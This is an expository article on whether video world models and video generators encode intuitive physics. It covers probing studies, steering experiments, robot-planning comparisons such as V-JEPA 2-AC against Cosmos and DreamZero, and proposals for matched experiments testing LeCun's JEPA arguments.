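A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's representations. To find out whether V-JEPA's representations distinguish possible from impossible events, they train a probe on its representations of some clips labeled possible or impossible, then test it on the representations of other labeled clips. A good score means the representations contain this distinction in a form the probe can use.

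The simplest kind is a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum. Suppose one number in a representation gives a ball's actual position and another gives the position where it should be, so that an event is impossible if the two differ by a lot in either direction. No weighted sum can detect this, because large positive and large negative differences push the sum opposite ways. A probe with one extra layer can detect it easily, but it does so by comparing the two numbers itself, which the model may never have done.

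A high score from a powerful probe is ambiguous, and a simple probe may score low even when the information is present. Neither kind of probe can show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A network might represent a ball's speed in a way that doesn't affect the video it produces.

Probes can also pick up accidental differences between the clips. To check for this, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, retrained their most powerful probe with scrambled answers, and its accuracy fell to about chance. They also shuffled the frames of the test clips. Scores usually dropped sharply, but V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 did not change, so the probe's score in that case didn't depend on the order of events.

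### Opposite rankings in the same month

In a probing study from June 2026, Punzo and colleagues found that the generator LTX-Video lagged behind V-JEPA and VideoMAE. But a second group, in another probing study from the same month, found that generators were ahead.

Punzo and colleagues used two benchmarks. On Minimal Video Pairs, a probe has to label both clips in a pair correctly, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. On IntPhys 2, it has to rate both physically possible clips in each set of four above both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose the top two clips, so a random ranking succeeds one time in six.

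They tried a linear probe, which received an average over the whole clip, and an attention probe, which can learn which places and moments to concentrate on. These are the percentages for the best layer of each model:

| Model | Minimal pairs, linear | Minimal pairs, attention | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
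| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

LTX-Video ranks last on both benchmarks with the attention probe, but with the linear probe it ranks first on minimal pairs and a close second on IntPhys 2.

The ranking of the top models in the IntPhys 2 column is uncertain. The test set has 51 scenes, so VideoMAE's lead over V-JEPA 2 is about four scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by around 12 points between training runs. But VideoMAE learned by reconstructing pixels, and its representations contain at least as much readable information on this test as V-JEPA's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting pixels leaves a network without any grasp of physical events.

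In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on three generators: a small version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. The probes had to judge single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel. Wan averaged 81.27%, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat every V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE model in the comparison.

They obtained the generators' representations in an unusual way. Instead of following the field of arrows from noise to a finished video, they started from a real clip and followed the arrows backwards:

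earlier point = later point − step size × arrow at the later point.

An exact reversal would use the arrow at the earlier point, which the program hasn't computed yet. The accumulated error is roughly proportional to the step size, so taking 100 steps instead of 20 cuts it to about a fifth. The probe's accuracy for Wan was 82% with 100 steps and 57% with 20, even though the generator could still recreate the original clip fairly well from the noise it reached in 20 steps.

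### Why the rankings differ

The choice of benchmark explains less of the conflict than one might expect. More than half of Punzo and colleagues' minimal pairs come from InfLevel, one of the two benchmarks on which Esmati and colleagues found generators ahead. When Esmati and colleagues tested IntPhys 2, generators and the other models were roughly level, all scoring between about 55% and 68%.

The type of probe explains more of the difference between the studies. Esmati and colleagues used linear probes, and when Punzo and colleagues did the same, they also found a generator slightly ahead on minimal pairs and about level with the best model on IntPhys 2. The disagreement comes mainly from the more powerful attention probe, which only Punzo and colleagues tried. It raised V-JEPA's score on minimal pairs by 47 points and LTX-Video's by 33. So V-JEPA seems to hold more information in total,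 while the generator holds slightly more in a form that a linear probe can read.

The studies also summarised their probe results differently. Punzo and colleagues reported the score from each model's best layer, while Esmati and colleagues compared average scores over all layers. Averaging lowers the score of a model whose physical information is concentrated in a few layers.

The remaining difference is how the researchers obtained the generators' representations. Punzo and colleagues sampled LTX-Video at ten noise levels without running it backwards. Esmati and colleagues argue that the physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to video. If so, Punzo and colleagues would have underestimated the generator. The collapse at 20 steps fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that a rough reversal puts the network in states that never occur in normal use. Probing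 the same generator both ways on the same clips would settle the question, but neither study did this.

The evidence on model size is equally mixed. Larger generators generally did better in Yuan and colleagues' likelihood test. But the smallest of the three generators Esmati and colleagues tested scored highest, and Punzo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger versions of the same model.

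Both studies found that generators contain readable information about whether an event is possible. Esmati and colleagues also probed the compressed code that the generators receive as input, and the probe performed exactly at chance. Since the network has no other source for this information about the clip, the code must contain it in a form the probe couldn't read, and the network makes it easier to read. This suggests that the generators store more than surface appearance.

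### Finding speed and gravity

A network could use crude cues to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether an event is possible. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (October 2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues looked for specific physical quantities in three larger generators, Wan2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two balls colliding and a thrown ball, and trained linear probes to estimate the exact values. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

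R² for the rolling ball's speed was 0.98 in Wan2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5 and 0.91 in Open-Sora. R² for the strength of gravity, which varied from video to video, was 0.92, 0.90 and 0.61 respectively. Gravity determines how the ball's speed changes, which no single frame shows, so the network has to combine information from several frames.

Kneifl and colleagues got these results by reading only the positions around the ball, which make up 1–2% of the representation. When they averaged over the whole picture, R² for gravity in Wan2.1 fell from 0.92 to 0.13. This drop would be expected if the information is concentrated at the object. A signal of size 1 at 1.5% of positions and 0 elsewhere averages 0.015, which is easily lost among the values from the background. This dilution also helps explain why an attention probe, which can concentrate on the object, did so much better on minimal pairs than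 a linear probe that used an average.

They added noise to the simulated videos and passed each one through the network once. Their high scores count against the strongest version of Esmati and colleagues' argument, because physical information can be read without retracing the generator's path.

To check that the probes weren't relying on the look of one scene, Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, the camera angle, the number of balls or the shape of the object. They kept each probe's weights fixed and used ten videos of the new scene to adjust only the scale and offset of its output. The typical R² was then 0.88 for Wan2.1 and 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Without the adjustment, nearly half of all the tests did worse than always predicting the average. The generators seem to represent differences in speed similarly across scenes, but not on a common scale.

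These findings are compatible with the poor results on FlipTest and the failure to follow prompts about the Moon's gravity, because the probes read representations of a complete video, in which the network has access to the ball's whole path beneath the noise. In Wan2.1, the representation of the moments before a collision already contained much of the information about the speed afterwards. The network didn't have to predict that speed, because it processes all the frames together, including those after the collision. A generator that has to continue a single picture has no later frames to use, so it can fail to work out what motion should follow even if it is good at measuring motion that is already there.

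### Does the generator use what it represents?

To find out whether readable information affects a model's output, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Esmati and colleagues did this by adding noise to one layer of a generator at a time and measuring how much less plausible the video became. In Wan, noise in the early layers did the most damage, peaking around the third to fifth, although the probes worked best at the twenty-second. The layers where physical information is easiest to read are evidently not the ones that most affect the video's plausibility.

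Esmati and colleagues used their own probes to judge how plausible the damaged videos were, which weakens the experiment. If noise in an early layer degrades the picture generally, the probe may classify blur or distortion as a physical violation. Human raters or an independent measurement of the motion would have been better.

Kneifl and colleagues made a more specific change, pushing the representation in one layer towards the direction that a probe associated with a ball rolling right. They first had each generator produce videos of a ball that could roll either way, and kept 52 random starting points from which it rolled left. They then generated the videos again from those starting points, applying the push during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. A separate program tracked the ball in the finished videos.

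| Generator | Rolled right after a rightward push | Rolled right when the prompt asked for it | Rolled right after a leftward push | Still clearly rolled left after a leftward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The rightward push reversed the ball more often than a written instruction did, and a leftward push never made it roll right. So the information that the probe found influences the video. The last column shows that the method is also rather destructive. After a leftward push, the balls should have kept rolling left, but in two thirds of Open-Sora's videos the tracking program could no longer identify clear leftward motion.

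A ball's rolling direction is a very simple property that a generator could represent without any knowledge of mechanics. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer speed or gravity. Steering worked only with a separate setting for every position in the video, and 200 videos were too few to learn these settings for those two quantities. Probes can recover the strength of gravity from a generator's representation of a falling ball, but no experiment discussed here has changed the represented strength and checked whether the ball then falls faster.

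## Planning and robot control

A robot picking up a mug has to choose among many possible movements, so it helps if the robot can predict the result of each. LeCun prefers this kind of prediction to any quiz about videos as a test of understanding. He defines a world model by the ability to predict the results of one's own actions, according to ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026). A generator can produce a convincing video of a hand lifting a mug without being able to predict which grips will hold and which will slip.

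LeCun also often says that no robot is as capable as a house cat, and that no car learns to drive in the twenty hours or so that a teenager needs. Both statements still hold in December 2026. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas, and their developers used far more than twenty hours of driving data. Robots still often fail at simple household tasks. However, the twenty-hour figure leaves out the teenager's previous seventeen years of moving around in the world. A fair comparison would count earlier experience for both the person and the machine, or for neither.

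### How planning works

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, planned a robot arm's movements with a JEPA called V-JEPA 2-AC (the letters stand for "action-conditioned").

1. The encoder turns the current camera picture and a picture of the goal into representations.
2. The program proposes many possible actions, or sequences of actions.
3. For each one, the world model predicts the representation of what the camera would show afterwards. For a sequence, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.
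4. The program measures how far each final prediction is from the representation of the goal.
5. It keeps the closest candidates, proposes new ones similar to them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

Suppose the gripper should move 10 centimetres to the right, and the first candidates are −6, −1, 3 and 7 centimetres. The best two average 5, so the program proposes new moves around 5, such as 2, 4, 7 and 9. The best two of these average 8. The arm hasn't moved yet, because the program has tried all these moves only in the model.

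Replanning after each action makes up for an imprecise model. In one reaching test, the correct move was 10 centimetres, but a move of about 5 centimetres scored best under V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions. If every move covered only half the remaining distance, that distance would still shrink from 10 centimetres to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. A robot can therefore reach its goal even if every prediction is wrong by a wide margin, so success in reaching tests is weak evidence that a model predicts accurately.

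Prediction errors do more harm in grasping. Suppose that 10 out of 800 candidate actions would grasp a cup. The model correctly predicts a grasp for those 10, but also wrongly predicts one for 5% of the other 790. About 40 of the 50 predicted successes are then false. The program picks whichever candidate looks best, so it can easily pick one of these. A planner needs a model that responds to small differences in the scene or the action, and the generators in FlipTest failed to do this.

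### V-JEPA 2-AC against a video generator

Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder, which had learned from over a million hours of internet video. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely operated robot arm. The recordings included the gripper's movements, but no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. They tested the model on arms of the same type in two labs that didn't appear in the training videos.

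They compared it with two other systems. Octo outputs movements directly, having learned to imitate more than a million robot recordings. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator, which the researchers trained further on the arm videos so that it could predict the results of actions. These are the success rates in the lab where they tested all three, with ten attempts at each task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | Octo |
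|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% | 10% |

The comparison with Cosmos is directly relevant to LeCun's argument because both models used the same planning method on the same robot and the same kind of graphics processor. To choose each action, V-JEPA 2-AC tried 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, or one every 2 milliseconds, while Cosmos tried 800 in 4 minutes, or one every 300 milliseconds. Predicting representations was therefore about 150 times faster per candidate.

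This strongly supports LeCun's complaint that generating pictures is a wasteful way to plan. It is weaker evidence that the generator had learned less physics, because Cosmos searched only a tenth as many candidates and might have done better with more. Assran and colleagues also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so nobody had much experience adapting it.

The success rates also depend on the set-up. Across both labs, V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in 5 of 20 attempts when grasping was the whole task, but it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts when it had to pick up the box and place it, even though that also requires a grasp.

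People did some of the planning as well. For each pick-and-place task, the researchers supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result. The program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of actions. Without the intermediate pictures, the model would have had to plan much further ahead, which Assran and colleagues say is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked.

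### Smaller JEPAs that learn from scratch

V-JEPA 2-AC relies on a very large encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), co-written by LeCun, describes a JEPA with only 15 million parameters, trained directly on recordings of simulated tasks. The model represents each picture with 192 numbers and prevents collapse with the bell-curve penalty from *LeJEPA*. Training takes a few hours on one graphics processor.

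On Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into a given position, LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time. DINO-WM, an earlier JEPA with a frozen pretrained encoder, succeeded 92% of the time, and PLDM, an earlier JEPA that learned from scratch, succeeded 78% of the time. LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, but it did slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

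Relative to the other models, LeWorldModel did worst on the simplest task, moving a dot from one room to another through a door. A linear probe could read the dot's position from the model's representation almost perfectly, so Maes and colleagues suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure caused the poor result. A model can evidently represent the state of the world accurately and still plan poorly.

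When the researchers made LeWorldModel redraw the picture during training, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this test isolates the effect of the training goal much better than the comparison with Cosmos does. But the success rate varied by about 7.5 points between training runs. Removing dropout, a routine technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered it by 18 points. The 10-point drop might therefore disappear with different settings.

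LeWorldModel's goals were only 25 steps ahead. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) used goals 100 steps ahead and raised the success rate from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2%. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, the rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7%. LeWAM uses flow matching to propose likely actions and a JEPA to predict their results. This is compatible with LeCun's view, because he objects to generating pixels, not actions, but one of the best planners of this kind therefore contains a generative model.

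AMI Labs itself appears not to have published success rates for a real robot yet.

### Practising inside a generated world

Besides using a world model to plan as it acts, an agent can practise inside the model beforehand. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learns the video game Minecraft this way. One network compresses each frame into a code and learns to redraw the frame from it. A second network predicts the next code from the previous ones and the player's mouse and keyboard inputs. The agent then tries out actions in this generated game and improves through reinforcement learning.

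Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game itself during training. It then found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 inputs. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and imitated the recordings. Even when Dreamer 4 only imitated the recordings, without practising, the representations it had learned by predicting video were more useful for acting than Gemma 3's, despite Gemma 3's much larger training.

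People also played inside the generated game, choosing their own actions, and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. This is close to what LeCun wants from a world model, and the model learns by reconstructing images and generating their codes.

Dreamer 4 needed few recordings of actions to achieve this. Given the player's inputs for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept at least 85% of the accuracy gained from having all of them. It could also predict the effects of actions in parts of the game that it had seen only in videos without inputs. V-JEPA 2-AC also learns mostly from video and needs few recordings of actions.

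Minecraft is a poor guide to real physics, though, because most of its blocks stay in the air when a player removes whatever is under them. Dreamer 4's world model also has a memory of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on videos of a robot, and people could steer the generated arm to pick up objects, but the study didn't test control of a real robot.

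### Generating the future and acting it out

Some robots now use video generators directly. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, turned Wan2.1 into a robot controller called DreamZero. It receives camera pictures and a written instruction, then generates the next stretch of video together with the robot's movements. In terms of probability,

P(video and movements) = P(video) × P(movements, given the video),

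where both factors also depend on the instruction and what the camera has shown so far. The first factor covers what should happen next, and the second covers which movements would make it happen.

This reverses the order in V-JEPA 2-AC, which starts from an action and predicts its result. DreamZero doesn't compare alternatives, and it can succeed without being able to predict what a wrong movement would do, so it doesn't quite pass LeCun's test.

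Ye and colleagues at Nvidia trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings. They tested it in new places with new objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On familiar kinds of task it averaged 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten kinds of task absent from its robot training, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%.

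The vision-language-action models in those comparisons had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Versions without that earlier training, which learned from the same robot recordings as DreamZero, scored below 1% on the new tasks. The models also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that generating video teaches a model things about movement that text and still images don't. That supports LeCun's claim about text but counts against his claim about pixels.

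The scores include partial credit, so they are higher than the completion rates. On a second type of robot, DreamZero averaged 49% on new tasks but completed only 22.5% of them. The vision-language-action models often earned credit by reaching for an object, regardless of the instruction.

Most of DreamZero's failures came from the generated video. If the video showed the wrong movement, the robot carried it out faithfully. Errors in a generator's physics can therefore become errors in the robot's behaviour. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives examples of such physics errors, including objects that appear, vanish or deform.

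DreamZero largely avoids the build-up of errors by replacing its generated frames with real camera frames after each stretch of movement. It is also much faster than Cosmos was. Several changes, including using only one denoising step, cut the time to generate each stretch from 5.7 seconds to 0.15. But it generates only one future each time. Trying 8,000 candidates one after another, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, would take 20 minutes even at that speed.

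DreamZero also partly answers LeCun's challenge about learning speed. It adapted to a new type of robot with 30 minutes of recordings. Like the teenager, it drew on a great deal of earlier experience.

### Success without understanding

Another controller built on Wan2.1 shows that further training can achieve a lot, but also that a high score can be misleading. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the generator on videos of people and robots handling objects, with detailed captions. According to an automatic judge, the generator's videos followed instructions for a robot in 4% of test cases before this training and 90% afterwards.

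The researchers then tested the controller on a real two-armed robot, without training it for the specific tasks. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 40.0% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and 20.5% for Fast-WAM, both trained on the same robot data. Fast-WAM learns from video but doesn't generate video of the future while the robot is working. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) describes another controller, FLUX-mimic, which learns to predict video and actions together but doesn't need to generate the full video when it acts. If controllers like these catch up, that will suggest that generating video is useful mainly as training, and that a robot can act on internal representations, as LeCun recommends.

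On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, most recent controllers score above 94%, but they seem to achieve much of this by repeating the demonstrations they trained on. When researchers moved the objects or changed the task, π0.5's score fell from 96.9% to 11.0%, and Video Prediction Policy 2's fell from 98.8% to 45.0%. On new combinations of familiar objects, layouts and goals, the score of a controller based on Cosmos fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. These controllers resemble the small generators that copied the nearest training example instead of learning how balls move. Robot scores are hard to interpret unless the tests include such changes.

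RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, is harder. Video Prediction Policy 2 came first with 32.3% after training for the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, came second with 22.5%, ahead of most of the specialised controllers in the comparison, including π0.5, which scored 6.9%.

Some of these tasks test more than physical skill. When Guo, Yan and colleagues added a vision-language model to choose the next subtask, average success on five groups of RoboDojo tasks rose from 27.6% to 57.6%. Success at tic-tac-toe rose from 0% to 38%. The robot could already move the pieces to some extent, but it needed another model to decide where they should go.

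### Language models in control

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That is much higher than any of the household results, and it comes from a real workplace. But a production line uses the same parts repeatedly, and engineers can arrange the setting to suit the robot, so a high success rate there is more evidence of reliability than of an ability to handle unfamiliar objects. Even 96% may not be enough for long jobs. If it is the success rate per part and failures are independent, the robot would pack ten parts in a row without a failure only 66% of the time.

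In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This result is hard to reconcile, at least in simulation, with LeCun's remark in April that language systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world. How much physics the model needed depends on how much of the control it did itself, because choosing where to walk and what to grasp requires less knowledge of physics than balancing the body and moving each joint, which a separate controller can handle. A simulator also leaves out many difficulties of real robots, such as worn motors and unreliable sensors.

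ARC-AGI-3 tests another part of LeCun's idea of intelligence, the ability to cope with something new. It places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the worlds, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

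Like the new mathematical proofs, these results are evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have absorbed, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models understand the physical world. In ARC-AGI-3, the model chooses from a short list of actions, and each move has an exact result on a grid. A hand closing on a mug can move in infinitely many ways, and a difference of a few millimetres can decide whether the mug slips. LeCun already accepts that language models do well with discrete symbols. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also differ by almost 30 points, which shows how much the set-up around the same model can contribute.

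### No shared benchmark

Apart from the test of V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos, none of these studies compares a JEPA with a video generator on the same robot tasks. The researchers gave the systems different kinds of goals and compared them with different rivals:

| System | How it receives the goal | Where it acted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pictures | Real arms | Octo and Cosmos |
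| LeWorldModel | Picture | Simulation | Other JEPAs, imitation and reinforcement learning |
| Dreamer 4 | Task label | Minecraft | Agents that imitate recordings |
| DreamZero | Written instruction | Real robots | Vision-language-action models |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | Written instruction | Real robot and simulation | Vision-language-action models, other video-based controllers and GPT-6 Astra |

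V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% for placing a cup can't be compared directly with DreamZero's 39.5% on new tasks, because V-JEPA 2-AC was given pictures of the intermediate steps and handled only a cup or a box, while DreamZero was given only a sentence and was tested on ten different tasks.

The form of the goal also matters outside the laboratory, where someone who wants a robot to clear the table can say so but may not have a picture of the cleared table. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting V-JEPA 2-AC to a language model so that it can accept written goals.

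## Experiments that would separate the positions

When one video model beats another, the two usually differ in training goal, training videos, computing budget, size and how researchers tested them. Any of these differences could explain the result.

Qu, Morel and colleagues, including LeCun, came closer to a fair comparison than most in *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (2026). They trained a JEPA and VideoMAE on the same simulations of fluids and swarming particles. They then used each model's representations to estimate quantities such as the Reynolds number, which indicates how readily a flow turns turbulent. The JEPA's errors were 28% to 51% lower. But the models differed in two ways besides their training goal. The JEPA's encoder was a convolutional network while VideoMAE's was a transformer, and the JEPA predicted upcoming frames while VideoMAE filled in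 hidden patches.

Experiments need to match the training videos as well as the network. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE at the same size, the clearest difference was V-JEPA's lead on minimal pairs, but the models had learned from different videos. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems.

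### One network, three targets

A decisive experiment would train networks with the same architecture on the same videos, with the same computing budget. Some would predict pixels, some a compressed code that a decoder can turn back into pixels, and some learned representations, as a JEPA does. The budget would have to cover every part, including the decoder and the JEPA's target encoder.

The experiment also has to separate what a model predicts from how it handles uncertainty, because V-JEPA and a diffusion generator differ in both. For each of the three prediction targets, researchers could train one version to make a single guess and another to sample from many possible futures, which gives six versions. Because results vary between training runs, they would train each version three times at each of four sizes, for a total of 72 models. Minor settings can also affect results, as dropout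 did for LeWorldModel, so each version should get the same number of tuning attempts.

Researchers could also run a test on simulated video, rendering each scene twice, once against a plain wall and once in front of moving leaves. If LeCun is right that generative models waste capacity on detail, the JEPA's advantage over them should be larger in the scenes with leaves.

The hardest part is testing all the models in the same way. A JEPA produces no picture, and the prediction errors of two models are in different units. One solution is to train the same kind of small probe on each frozen model to read an object's position and speed from real clips, then apply it to the model's predictions. If a ball ends up 1.2 metres away and the probe's estimate is 1.0 metres, the error is 20 centimetres for either kind of model. Researchers would also need to measure the probe's error on real footage of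 the same moment, so that they don't mistake the probe's errors for the model's.

Experiments should score velocity separately from position. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that probes usually recovered positions with errors of 0–7%, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. Velocity errors were roughly 2 to 15 times larger in models that learned from pictures than in models that received the simulator's exact state. The paper also found that a model can score well on a task despite making poor predictions.

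The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured V-JEPA's surprise in two ways: over the whole frame, and only at the place and time where an impossible event became visible. On tests of continuous motion, a model trained on children's head-camera video scored about 80% by the whole-frame measure, while a large V-JEPA trained on internet video scored about 68%. By the local measure, the head-camera model scored 54% and the internet-video model 73%. A matched experiment should report both measures so that researchers can't choose the one that suits them.

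### What partial versions have found

Kosova and Croce (2026) ran a small version of this experiment in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*. They trained two identical encoders, each with 4.9 million parameters, on the same videos of a simulated two-legged walker. One learned by reconstructing the video and the other by V-JEPA's method.

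The encoder that learned by redrawing kept more of the physics. A linear probe explained 78% of the variation in the walker's posture, velocity and height from its representations, compared with 47% for the JEPA. This fits the worry that a JEPA may discard things that matter. But the JEPA's predictions drifted less. Working from its own output for up to 47 steps, the JEPA's predictor had an average error 6.5 times what it would have been with the true representation at every step, compared with 8.0 times for the redrawing encoder's predictor.

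A representation that omits half the walker's state may drift less simply because it has less to get wrong. In the extreme case, a collapsed encoder never drifts. Measuring the drift in centimetres and degrees would show whether the JEPA predicted the walker better or just predicted less about it. The scene contains no leaves or passers-by, so the JEPA gains little here from ignoring detail. The JEPA was also harder to train. Hiding about 90% of the frame, as V-JEPA usually does, made training unstable, so Kosova and Croce hid about half.

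*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares two models with the same network that planned the movements of a point in a two-dimensional simulation. One predicted future representations and the other predicted future observations. The model that predicted representations held up better with more unpredictable noise and longer plans, with the largest gap at 25 steps. This supports LeCun's explanation of why the prediction target matters, though in a simulation where the researchers knew exactly which part of the input was noise.

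Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, used real robot videos. They took the part of a generator that compresses frames into a code and redraws them from it, and trained versions of it further with different additional goals. They then trained the same diffusion model on each version's code. The versions redrew frames equally well, so they differed in how they organised information. On videos from unfamiliar robot set-ups, adding the goal of predicting the next code cut the pixel error by 14%, while adding the goal of predicting the next frame's pixels didn't reduce it.

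That result favours LeCun's target, but the better code needed about 35 times as many training updates to redraw frames equally well. Scardecchia and Yang removed the need for these extra updates by giving the decoder an earlier frame, so the code had to carry only what had changed. With equal training, the new decoder and the goal of predicting the next code together cut the error on unfamiliar set-ups by 24%; the decoder alone accounted for 13%. Their system still generates video, so it counts against the claim that generation and predictable representations are incompatible.

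In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested six existing encoders with the same diffusion model and robot data. They gave each system the start and end of a real movement and had it search for the actions in between. Over four steps, the error was 0.42 with V-JEPA 2.1's representations and 0.54 to 0.66 with the three encoders trained to reconstruct images. Larger diffusion models narrowed the gap when a separate robot controller acted inside the generated world, but the encoders trained to reconstruct images still did worse in the search for actions.

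The six encoders were trained on different data, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The advantage also isn't specific to JEPA, since SigLIP 2, which was trained on images paired with text, had the lowest single-step error. None of these four studies trained whole networks from scratch on natural video with each target at several sizes.

### Four tests and what would count against each side

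Researchers could then run four tests on the matched models. The predictions below follow from each side's arguments, though neither side has endorsed them.

| Test | LeCun's side predicts | The scaling side predicts | Against LeCun's side | Against the scaling side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen speeds and masses | JEPA's errors fall with size and generators' don't | Generators' errors fall with size and variety of data | Generators do as well as JEPAs, or JEPAs don't improve either | Generators stay flat while JEPAs improve |
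| Minimal pairs | JEPAs respond to the deciding detail | Larger generators learn to respond to it | JEPAs do no better than guessing, or generators match them | Generators do no better than guessing at any size |
| Planning success per hour of robot data | JEPAs need fewer hours | Generators need no more hours once they have learned from enough video | Generators need as few hours or fewer | Generators need many more hours, even with unlimited time to plan |
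| As much video as a child sees | JEPAs pass tests that infants pass | Generators come close, or efficiency doesn't matter | JEPAs fail | JEPAs pass and generators fail |

Kang and colleagues found that generators failed outside their training range, so the first test should train a JEPA on the same clips for comparison. Because a camera can't see mass, the opening of each clip has to reveal it, for example through a collision. If ball A loses 1 metre per second and ball B gains 2, A must be twice as heavy as B, because the momentum A loses equals the momentum B gains. The test clips should use masses outside the training range, and the model can use the ratio from the first collision to predict a second.

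FlipTest's pairs would work for a JEPA if researchers filmed both outcomes. The JEPA would use the opening to predict a representation of the ending, and the real ending closer to that prediction would count as its answer. Researchers could give generators the same test, in addition to having them produce a video. Scoring by pairs would also give no credit for a fixed bias like the one V-JEPA 2 showed in the falling-ball experiment.

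The planning test should use the same robot, the same goals and several amounts of robot data, such as 1, 10 and 100 hours. Researchers would have to run it twice, once giving every model the same time per action and once giving every model the same number of candidate actions. The first run would measure which model is more useful on a robot, and V-JEPA 2-AC's speed would help it there. The second would better measure what each model has learned.

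### As much video as a child sees

LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old makes efficiency part of what "human-level" means. A model that needs a million hours of video to learn what an infant learns in a few months may reach the same ability, but it doesn't learn as a human does.

In the most encouraging result for JEPA, Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on 128 hours of tutorial videos, about two weeks of waking life for a small child. On the original IntPhys test, the model still picked the impossible clip more than 70% of the time for every principle they considered. However, they kept computation fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times.

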